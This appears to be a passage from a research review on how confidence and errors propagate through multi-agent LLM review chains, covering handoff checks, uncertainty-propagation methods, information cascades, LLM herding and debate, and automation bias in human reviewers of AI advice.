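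|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the final check could only flag errors, not correct them or send the report back, so the 2.3-point gap between the first two columns is probably chance. This design caused part of the final check's disadvantage, and a fairer comparison would let the check return the report for repair. In the first experiment, the program still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so a final check that could return the report might have removed many of them.

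The checks also had the correct values, which a company would not normally have before its Researcher found them. With this advantage, the program wrongly rejected a correct figure in only one of 266 interventions. A model that had to find the right line in a filing would make more mistakes, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what checks at handoffs can do for errors of this size.

The agents were weak by 2026 standards, which could affect the results in either direction. Stronger agents might notice more false figures without help, but would probably also make better use of corrections. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the false number but didn't add the right one. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the drop in the quality score. The score measured internal consistency and didn't check reports against the filings, so a polished report built on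 a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

The paper's advice on where to put checks is less secure, because it overstates how steeply checks weaken along the chain. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. The paper infers that 89.3% of errors escape at the last handoff and that a check there is hardly worthwhile. But these percentages are shares of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of those remained in the Writer's report by the third check. Of the errors still present at each stage, the three checks flagged about 78%, 74% and 43%.

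The first check wasn't enough alone, either. It flagged three quarters of the errors, but 70.2% of the planted figures still appeared in the Analyst's text, and most of those disappeared only after the second check. Singh and Pawar didn't test a chain with only the first check.

They also multiply the three checks' miss rates, which assumes that the checks miss errors independently, and predict that 10.6% of errors would escape all three. The observed rate was 23.1%. The checks tended to miss the same errors, as panels of similar judges do.

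### Adding up inherited doubt

If the first reviewer does pass on a confidence, the next one has to combine it with its own, and the obvious way is to multiply them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain is right 90% of the time after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.

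A chain can be miscalibrated even when each of its steps is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time and report 50% confidence. Multiplying these gives 25% for the chain. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the chain succeeds 50% of the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never succeeds. Working out which figure is right requires a record of how often the whole chain succeeds.

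Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, offer a more flexible rule that also works when an agent has several inputs. Let *u* be the agent's doubt about its own step, *r*ₚ the total doubt attached to input *p*, and *α*ₚ the probability that the agent accepts that input if it is wrong. The total doubt about the agent's output is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) ∏ (1 − *α*ₚ*r*ₚ).

The output is right only if the agent makes no mistakes of its own and accepts none from its inputs. Since the agent can't know which inputs are wrong, it reports how much it relied on each one, and the method uses that as *α*ₚ.

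In one test case, four painters each work three eighths of a day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one worked. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third got it right. A fourth agent, which had to summarize their work, sided with the two and reported only 10% doubt. The two wrong agents had 20% and 30% doubt, and the summarizer put its reliance on each at 0.9. The third had 5% doubt and a reliance of 0.3. The rule gives

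1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469,

so a system that sends doubtful answers to a person would be much more likely to send this one.

But the rule would have given the same 47% if the two agents had been right. It treats each accepted input as another chance to go wrong, and never as support for the others. If an agent fully accepts ten inputs that each have 10% doubt, total doubt is at least 65%, even when all ten agree. This may be sensible when the inputs are separate facts that all have to be true, but when they are answers to the same question, the rule ignores any evidence their agreement provides.

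Liu and colleagues tested the rule as a way of ranking answers, where this matters less. They used four-agent systems built from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on school mathematics, medical questions and programming. In the main tests on final answers, the median gain in AUROC was 7.3%. When Qwen3-8B agents answered medical questions in a chain, the AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.791. AUROC fell in a few settings, including from 0.715 to 0.677 for Qwen3-14B's token probabilities on school mathematics. A second measure tested how well the scores pick out answers to discard. Its median gain was 41%, but many of its starting values were close to zero, which makes relative gains look large.

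Agents reported their reliance on their inputs fairly accurately. When an input was wrong, agents that reported the least reliance on it repeated the error 5% of the time, compared with 97% for those that reported the most. But assuming full reliance on every input lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC by only about 0.01 on average, so most of the benefit came from including upstream doubt rather than from adjusting for reported reliance.

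The method takes about 0.2 seconds per question, compared with at least 41 seconds for an alternative that runs the whole system repeatedly. However, it depends on how well each agent estimates its own uncertainty, and a pipeline would still have to calibrate a figure like 0.469 before reporting it as a probability.

### Ways to carry doubt forward

A number is the easiest signal to pass on, but it leaves out the reason for the doubt. A confidence of 60% might reflect a missing contractor rule, which calls for another search, or an ambiguous question, which calls for asking the employee. The number may also carry little information. When Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

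A written caveat can describe the problem. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* compared caveats with numerical confidence scores by having a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times using web search. Questions on which its answers varied widely counted as uncertain. A separate predictor then tried to identify these questions from what the model passed on. With the answer alone, AUROC was 0.618. Adding a confidence score raised it to 0.667, adding a written description of the doubt raised it to 0.785, and adding the model's internal states raised it to 0.874. These results measure how much of the model's doubt survived the handoff, not whether anyone made better decisions with it. The next agent can also easily drop a caveat when it rewrites the text.

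A third option is to keep the rejected alternatives. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on every candidate answer with its probability and 64 numbers that summarize the model's internal state for that answer. A trained component then revises the probabilities as new evidence arrives. On one statistics question, the first model gave 92% to answer D and 5% to B, the correct answer. B rose to 77% after a second model's derivation and to 87% after a check of that derivation. Shi and colleagues picked this case because the method worked, but it shows the advantage of passing on B, which the second model would otherwise have had to come up with itself.

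They varied what the first model passed on to find out which part of the package mattered. On the reading task, for example, the first model received one third of a passage and the second received only the rest. The table gives the number of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

| Task (questions) | Before new evidence | Probabilities only | Text summary | Full package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, yes or no (1,000) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
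| General knowledge, yes or no (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| Mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| Questions needing several sources (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

The text summary, a 128-token account of the first model's evidence, achieved 83% of the full package's improvement across the four tasks, while probabilities alone achieved 38%. The internal states added some further benefit.

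LProp's answers also scored higher than those of four rival methods on all eight combinations of task and model. On the questions that needed several sources, though, the score gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the right one. LProp used the fewest tokens, on average 61% fewer than a method that stores written explanations and reflects on them. Some of its lead may come from training on hundreds or thousands of labeled questions for each task. It needs a model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide, and its trained parts don't transfer to a different model. Shi and colleagues tested it only on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the questions that needed several sources, it couldn't recover an answer that the first model had never considered.

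Links to sources preserve the evidence for a claim, but not the writer's doubt about it. They would be the natural remedy for the Boeing error, since the Reviewer could open the filing and compare the figures. Singh and Pawar mention links and structured data fields as alternatives but didn't test them, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Opening and reading a source takes time, and a link that nobody follows may just make the report look better supported.

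Links and caveats matter even more when a system stores its results. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent can save a low-confidence guess to memory and later present it as fact, and that agents sharing a memory can all pick up the same mistake. Saving the confidence level and source with each entry would reduce this risk.

For a pipeline built on commercial models, the best option for now is probably to pass on a short text with the main evidence, the strongest rejected alternative and a link to the source. The drawback is that the more reviewers see of the previous reviewer's reasoning, the more easily they can follow it instead of checking the work, which is how a cascade begins.

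## What happens when reviewers see or discuss each other's verdicts

### How a cascade starts

In a cascade, later reviewers follow earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that following others can be each person's best choice, so a cascade can happen even when nobody is lazy or eager to fit in.

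In one model, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has some private evidence and knows what everyone before them decided, but not what evidence those people had. Suppose these people are reviewers, half of the drafts they receive are sound, and each reviewer's own evidence points to the right verdict 70% of the time. A reviewer who finds the two verdicts equally likely to be right tosses a coin.

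1. The first reviewer has only private evidence, and follows it.
2. The second reviewer can infer the first one's evidence from the verdict. If the second reviewer's own evidence agrees, the verdict is the same. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the reviewer tosses the coin.
3. The third reviewer sees two approvals. A sound draft gets two approvals at the start 59.5% of the time and a flawed one 19.5% of the time, so the odds that this draft is sound are about 3 to 1. If the third reviewer's own evidence points to a flaw, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, or 57%. Approving is still the better bet.

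If the first two reviewers approve, the third approves whatever the draft looks like. The fourth reviewer knows this, so they learn nothing from the third approval and are in the same position. They and everyone after them approve too. If the first two reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer judges the draft as if they were the first.

By the tenth reviewer, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%. The chain settles on the right verdict 75.3% of the time and the wrong one 24.7%. Ten approvals therefore justify about 75% confidence in a draft, the same as two. Treating the ten approvals as independent would wrongly give 99.98%.

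| Each reviewer's evidence is right | Long chain is right | Majority of 21 independent reviewers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 83% |
| 70% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A long chain of reviewers does only slightly better than its first member would alone. Together the reviewers have plenty of evidence, but a verdict reveals a reviewer's evidence only if different evidence could have changed that verdict.

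Many pipelines send a draft back as soon as anyone rejects it, so a third reviewer sees only drafts with two approvals. In this model, that reviewer would never reject anything. A high base rate can have the same effect earlier. If 80% of drafts are sound, a draft that looks flawed to a 70% reviewer is still 63% likely to be sound, so a reviewer who approves anything more likely sound than not would approve every draft. Requiring 80% confidence to approve makes the first reviewer's verdict depend on the evidence again, but after two approvals the third reviewer would still approve everything.

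### What breaks a cascade

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a modest amount of new evidence can overturn it. In the example, the first two approvals justify 75% confidence, so a later reviewer whose evidence is right 80% of the time would follow that evidence even if it contradicted them. If this reviewer also approves, confidence should rise to 92%. Had this reviewer gone first, the weaker reviewers would have copied the verdict and confidence would have stayed at 80%. So when reviewers can see earlier verdicts, it makes sense to put the most accurate reviewer late in the chain.

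The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a version in which a cascade starts only once the evidence for one verdict is two pieces ahead, which happens if reviewers who are torn follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. When each reviewer's own evidence is right 70% of the time, this lowers the share of wrong cascades from 25% to 16%.

A more thorough remedy is to have some reviewers ignore the earlier verdicts. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) proved in *How fragile are information cascades?* that this can prevent wrong cascades from lasting. Under the best policy, the reviewer in position *t* relies only on private evidence with probability *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls in proportion to 1/*t*. Independent reviews can become rarer as the chain grows, but they should never stop. A pipeline could hide the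 earlier verdicts from a few reviewers chosen at random.

Reviewers could also pass on their evidence with their verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone sees the earlier evidence. A reviewer whose evidence contradicts the majority may still go along with it, but later reviewers see that evidence, and enough of it reverses the verdict. If each reviewer alone is right 70% of the time, the 21st verdict in such a chain would be right 97% of the time, compared with 75% when reviewers see only earlier verdicts. This is a reason to have reviewers write down what they found before they see anyone else's verdict.

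### Groups that converge without improving

The model's reviewers weigh evidence perfectly, which real people don't. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in groups of 12 estimated six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for being close to the truth. The students never spoke to each other, but between estimates they saw the group's average, all 12 estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

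When students saw each other's estimates, the estimates converged, but the error of the group's combined estimate didn't fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range than the middle, and sometimes outside it. Yet the students became more confident than they did on questions where they couldn't see each other's estimates.

This extra confidence was partly justified, although Lorenz and colleagues regard it as unearned. By the same formula as for averaged model predictions, if the estimates move closer together and the group's error stays the same, the members' own errors must have shrunk on average. So a typical student had some reason to be more confident in their own final estimate. An outsider who read the 12 final estimates had no such reason to trust the group more, because their average was hardly better than that of the more scattered initial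 estimates, even though 12 similar numbers look like strong confirmation.

The students who saw only an average also got poor information, because a few enormous guesses distorted it. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, but the ordinary average of all the first estimates was 2,644. Their geometric mean, which dampens extreme values, was 132. Other experiments have found that social influence makes groups more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes some of the disagreement between these findings to differences in how the estimates were distributed before people saw one another's answers. Estimates can therefore become more or less accurate as they converge, and the final estimates alone don't show which happened.

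Talking can also make people surer of a choice because they have to justify it, even if the other person contributes nothing. Heath and Gonzalez call this "rationale construction".

Minson (2011) found that the form of a discussion matters. In four studies of pairs estimating quantities, people gave too little weight to their partner's estimates, especially those far from their own. They moved further toward their partner's estimate, and became more accurate, when they asked about its basis than when they explained their own. Reaching a joint estimate through discussion also helped more than exchanging numbers. But long-term dance partners who both overestimated their competition scores didn't improve by working together, since neither could correct an error that both made.

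Agreement can also make people harder to correct later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes related work in which pairs lost their advantage once everyone could revise after seeing outside estimates. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to those estimates. In a review chain, two people who have already agreed on a draft may be especially unwilling to listen to a third.

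### When two people do better than one

Discussion can also make a pair more accurate than its better member. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) used a task like the one in Pescetelli and colleagues' wagering experiment, where a faint target appeared in one of two brief displays. Each person chose the display they thought contained the target, and the two discussed any disagreement until they reached a joint decision.

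The experimenters measured each person's sensitivity *s*, which is how sharply their accuracy improves as the target becomes easier to see. If partners can tell each other how confident they are on each trial, and nothing else about what they saw, the pair's best possible sensitivity is

*s*₍pair₎ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Two equally good observers should be 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. But if one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair should do worse than the better observer alone. At 30%, the pair should be about 8% less sensitive than the better observer. This is because the formula gives both partners' confidence equal weight, so a poor observer who feels sure can overrule a good one.

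Four experiments fit these predictions well. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar ability outperformed their better member. When the experimenters secretly added noise to one person's display, the pairs did no better on average than their better member, and most pairs with very unequal members did worse. Pairs that could exchange only their choices also did no better than their better member. Pairs that could talk but never learned which answers were right still benefited from working together. These results suggest that the benefit came from sharing confidence on each case rather than from learning over time whom to trust.

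That is encouraging for panels of similar reviewers, but it suggests that a strong reviewer and a much weaker one should not settle disagreements by who feels surer. The limit may be less strict in practice, because a pipeline with records of each reviewer's accuracy could give the weaker one less weight, whereas the participants didn't know that someone had blurred their display.

A pair doesn't need to talk to get this benefit. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same task alone and state their confidence, then matched them into 19 pairs for the analysis. Taking the more confident person's answer on each trial gave 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident of three people's answers raised accuracy to 71.9%.

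Koriat then studied questions that mislead most people. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area, and the majority was wrong on many of the questions.

| Whose answer counts | Accuracy when most people are right | Accuracy when most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
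| Less confident member | 79.2% | 31.9% |

Koriat's explanation is that people answer by drawing on a sample of cues and associations, and feel more confident the more consistently these favor one answer. People largely share the same pool of cues, so the answer it favors is both the most popular and the one people feel surest about. When the pool favors the wrong answer, as it does when people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident of two people is more likely to be wrong.

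Following the more confident reviewer is still a sensible rule on ordinary questions, where most people are right. Its errors fall on misleading questions, where other reviewers are also likely to agree with the mistake. Always following the less confident reviewer wouldn't help, since nobody knows in advance which questions are misleading. Koriat (2015) found that when pairs talked, they improved further on questions that most people got right and did even worse on the others, possibly because they exchanged arguments drawn from the same pool.

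### Herding among models

AI models also follow each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some groups could see how often others had downloaded each song.

In the new version, each agent was a model with an assigned background and taste in music. It picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about earlier choices, some saw how many recommendations each song had, and some saw the songs ranked by those counts. Hashemi and colleagues ran 13 models through 17 separate groups each, with 168,480 agents in total.

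The counts had a large effect. In the ranked groups, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models. Without the ranking, this was true of 12. When agents saw only counts, the models' recommendations differed from their independent choices, on average, about nine times as much as people's downloads had in Music Lab. When agents saw a ranking, they differed four times as much. In 15 of 16 human groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had, but the models showed no consistent correction of this kind.

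More capable models herded less. With ranked songs, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its departure from independent choices was −0.85. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, and Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far. With counts alone, the correlation was −0.55. Current frontier models are more capable than any of the 13 models, so they might herd even less on a similar task.

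However, a song recommendation has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. Following the counts may even have been reasonable, because an agent looking at 48 titles knows almost nothing about the songs. Herding fell when agents could pick 12 songs to read instead of four, though the overall pattern remained. A reviewer with a whole draft to read has much more evidence of its own than these agents had.

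The comparison with people is also inexact, because people listened to music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded the ones they wanted, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so the results might differ for a mixed panel.

### Does debate improve answers?

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over one or more rounds. The system then usually takes a vote. A vote without debate is simpler and uses less computation, so debate is worthwhile only if it improves on that vote.

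*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one small model at a time. The table gives average accuracy. Its debate figures are for debates in which every agent reads every other agent's answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
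| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the advantage of voting over debate comes entirely from one test of simple arithmetic, where a plain vote scored 99% and a two-round debate scored 76%. The two methods tied at about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic test was excluded. The results therefore support the claim that most of the gain comes from voting more strongly than they support the claim that debate does harm.

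Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. An agent's belief is like a bag with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, then adds a matching ball for each answer it sees in the debate. If all the agents start with the same bag, 60% of the answers they see will be right on average, so the expected share of right balls stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A particular debate may drift toward the truth or away from it, but debates have no overall tendency to do either.

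The main question is whether agents really update this way. In the bag model, they count answers and ignore arguments, although debate is meant to help good arguments prevail over bad ones. The theorem therefore can't show that arguments don't help. Better evidence that they don't comes from the experiments, where the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. When the team gave the agents different professional roles, two rounds of debate beat a plain vote on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%) but not on school mathematics.

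Debate did far better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Three models worked on logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. They discussed one character at a time and could change their answers after each discussion. The share of puzzles the group solved rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

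A stronger model broke ties, which may have raised the final score. It can't explain the whole gain, because the agents' own answers also improved, from 35% to 77% correct on the smallest puzzles. A more serious problem is that none of the six controlled comparisons had agents reconsider each character without seeing the other agents' arguments, so some of the improvement could come from working through the puzzle again.

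The debates also preserved correct majorities much more reliably than they corrected wrong ones. Agents that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%, while one weaker model did so in only 3.6%. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of position.

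It isn't clear why debate worked so much better here than in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. It may matter that the puzzles split into steps an agent can check, that the models started from very low accuracy, or that the teams mostly combined different models. Wu and colleagues found that the models' reasoning ability mattered most and that diversity added a modest benefit. Neither an extra round of debate nor showing the agents each other's confidence made a significant difference.

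*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) found that confidence did help when pairs of models exchanged scores that had first been calibrated on separate questions. In debates without confidence scores between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, when only one model started with the right answer, the pair agreed on it less than half the time. Calibrated scores raised the joint accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 78.3% to 83.3%. Llama, the stronger of the two, scored 82.0% alone, only 1.3 points below the pair.

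Part of that gain may come from how the system settled disagreements. With confidence scores, it took the more confident model's answer, while in plain debates it chose at random. But the individual models also usually ended up more accurate, so the scores probably improved the debate itself. This fits the experiments with people, in which exchanging confidence helped as long as a given level of confidence meant about the same thing for both partners. The agents in the study by Wu and colleagues rated their confidence from 1 to 10 without calibration, which may be why their scores didn't help.

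### Confidence after a debate

Debaters tend to become more confident as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and privately stated their chance of winning after each of their speeches. When a model debated a copy of itself, its average confidence rose from 64% to 75%, so by the end the two sides' stated chances added up to about 150% instead of 100%. Even when models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50% to 57%. In debates between different models, average confidence rose from 73% to 83%, and both sides finished above 75% in 62% of those debates.

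These figures measure confidence in winning, not in being right. Each model had to defend an assigned side, and a reviewer free to change its verdict might behave differently. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Each one stated its confidence just after writing a speech and before reading its opponent's speech from that round, so it may have given its own newest arguments too much weight. This resembles the rationale construction Heath and Gonzalez describe in people. Either way, a model's confidence just after arguing for an answer is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

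Counting how many debaters agree isn't a safe substitute. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 68% of the time and their unanimous answers 88% of the time. If a debate then brings all five to the same answer every time, without changing their average accuracy, the unanimous answers are right only 60% of the time. A system that uses the level of agreement as its confidence would then report its highest confidence even though agreement no longer carries any information. The discount that Elahi and colleagues fitted to pairs of debating models corrects for some of this, but it can't restore the original disagreement. A pipeline that uses debate should therefore save the answer each agent gave before seeing the others' and base its confidence on both those answers and the final ones.

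## What a model's agreement does to a human reviewer

A person who checks the policy assistant's drafts may see the verifier model's verdict before or after reaching their own. If both approve, the record shows two approvals in either case. But if the person saw the verifier's approval first, their own approval may partly repeat it, as later verdicts in a cascade repeat earlier ones.

### Confirmation, deference and reduced effort

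Confirmation happens when a reviewer has already reached a verdict and becomes surer of it because the model agrees. This is often reasonable, since independent agreement is evidence that the verdict is right. But reviewers become overconfident when they overrate the model's accuracy or independence, or when they gain confidence from its agreement but don't lose enough from its disagreement.

A reviewer who defers to the model adopts its verdict, or its level of confidence, in place of their own. A reviewer who puts in less effort still forms a verdict but reads less carefully because the model has already approved the work. Both can lead to what psychologists call automation bias, which is error caused by relying too much on a machine's advice.

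In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the first reviewer's approval raised the probability that an item is sound from 80% to 92.3%. Suppose that reviewer is the verifier and a person now reads the drafts it approved.

| The person | Approves sound drafts | Approves flawed drafts | Share sound after both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 90% | 30% | 97.3% |
| Copies the verifier half the time | 95% | 65% | 94.6% |
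| Reads less carefully | 90% | 60% | 94.7% |
| Always copies the verifier | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The second and third rows are almost the same, so we can't tell from the accuracy of the approved drafts which problem a pipeline has. But a person who copies the verifier may need to know how often it is wrong, while one who skims may need more time or a better reason to read closely. Hiding the verifier's verdict until the person has decided should help with both problems.

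### When the person judges first

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru et al., 2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms of 223 breasts. They rated each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with their first ratings and an AI tool's output, and could change either rating.

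The reviewers changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They raised their confidence in 372 readings and lowered it in 57. Their exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%.

In 325 readings only the confidence changed, and in 200 of those the AI had reported no findings. Residents attributed 83% of these changes to trusting the AI over their first judgment, and only 5.5% to a finding the AI had pointed out. Some of the 83% may reflect residents feeling confirmed by the AI rather than deferring to it, because the form offered only those two reasons and "other/unclear".

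How much of the extra confidence came from the AI is also uncertain, because no group reread the images without it, and a second look at one's own rating might be reassuring anyway. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified. Among breasts that the experts rated 4 or 5, the range in which doctors consider a biopsy, the share that residents also rated 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms. However, the experts' ratings are opinions rather than biopsy results.

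In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged 40 claims before and after receiving AI advice in several rhetorical styles. Most styles improved their accuracy, but every style raised their confidence, even when accuracy didn't improve.

A model can make people who never meet agree with each other more. In *The explanation makes sense*, the news-labeling study, people's labels matched the reference labels 47% of the time both before and after they saw the AI's label and explanation, but their agreement with one another, on a standard measure, rose from 0.18 to 0.28. Someone who judged the labels by how many annotators agreed would have wrongly concluded that they had improved. People changed 20% of their labels after a detailed explanation and 8% after a brief one, although the AI matched the reference labels about equally often in both groups.

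An AI's effect on a person's confidence can last after the advice stops. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. In the middle round, they gave their own answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

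People's average confidence moved toward the AI's in the middle round and stayed closer to it in the last round, when the AI was gone. Their accuracy didn't change. Moving toward the AI's confidence worsened calibration for the 201 people who were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and improved it for the smaller number who had been more confident than the AI. In the first round, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later rounds the correlation was close to zero.

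That last finding is a problem for any system that settles disagreements by following whoever is more confident. Li and colleagues used this rule in one condition, and people with poorer calibration had less accurate joint decisions. The evidence is limited because no group completed all three rounds without an AI, and the fall from a correlation of 0.17 could be partly due to chance. Telling people after each question whether they were right weakened the effect, so a pipeline could probably reduce it by regularly showing reviewers their own results.

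### When the model's verdict comes first

People who see advice before they commit to an answer may never find out what they would have thought without it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong.

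In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI available, they declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
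|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence rated | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The advice replaced correct answers as well as admissions of ignorance. In the experiment with payment reminders, the share of wrong answers among unpaid participants rose from 40% to 87%.

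Only one experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions that people got right. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but people got only 10% right. People weren't rating a probability, so the close match without AI may be partly luck, but the scale can't explain the 66-point gap with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. That doesn't quite follow, since the participants didn't know it was wrong, and someone whose AI tools are usually right has some reason to trust a fluent answer about a film they barely remember. The newer models the team tried, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered these questions correctly, except the hardest one. So the experiments show what happens when AI advice is bad, but not how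 often it makes people worse off.

Sensible delegation is a weaker explanation for the effect of payment. Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders, and they got more questions right when AI was available. The advice was equally bad in both cases, so unpaid participants could evidently have been more skeptical. The team didn't record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere.

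Experts face a less extreme version of the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 18 dental students, dentists and dental radiologists looked for early decay on X-rays of 369 tooth surfaces. At least four weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI tool's markings on the images. The tool rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly half of the decay.

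| | Decay missed, alone | Decay missed, with AI | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41% | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Dentists | 28% | 36% | 8% | 3% |
| Radiologists | 22% | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| AI tool by itself | 45% | | 1% | |

The dentists' and radiologists' errors became more like the tool's, with more missed decay and fewer false alarms. If leaving a decayed surface unmarked counts as approving it, the radiologists' false approval rate rose from 22% to 30%. Overall accuracy in detecting and grading decay improved significantly only for the students, but confidence rose in every group, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Among students and dentists, the gap between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones narrowed, so their confidence became a weaker sign of whether they were right. Each group had only six people, so the sizes of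 these changes are uncertain.

The tool marked only about 1% of sound surfaces, so a mark on the X-ray was strong evidence of decay. A missing mark was weak evidence that a surface was sound, so people who give the tool's agreement equal weight whether or not it marked the surface will be too confident about unmarked surfaces.

With the AI, sessions were 12 minutes shorter on average, and nobody took longer. This could reflect reduced effort, but everyone was also doing the task for the second time. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Participants planned events such as a work retreat, and the researchers had deleted a key step from the AI's suggested plan. Those who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step. In a second experiment,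 the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it made them more confident in their own planning.

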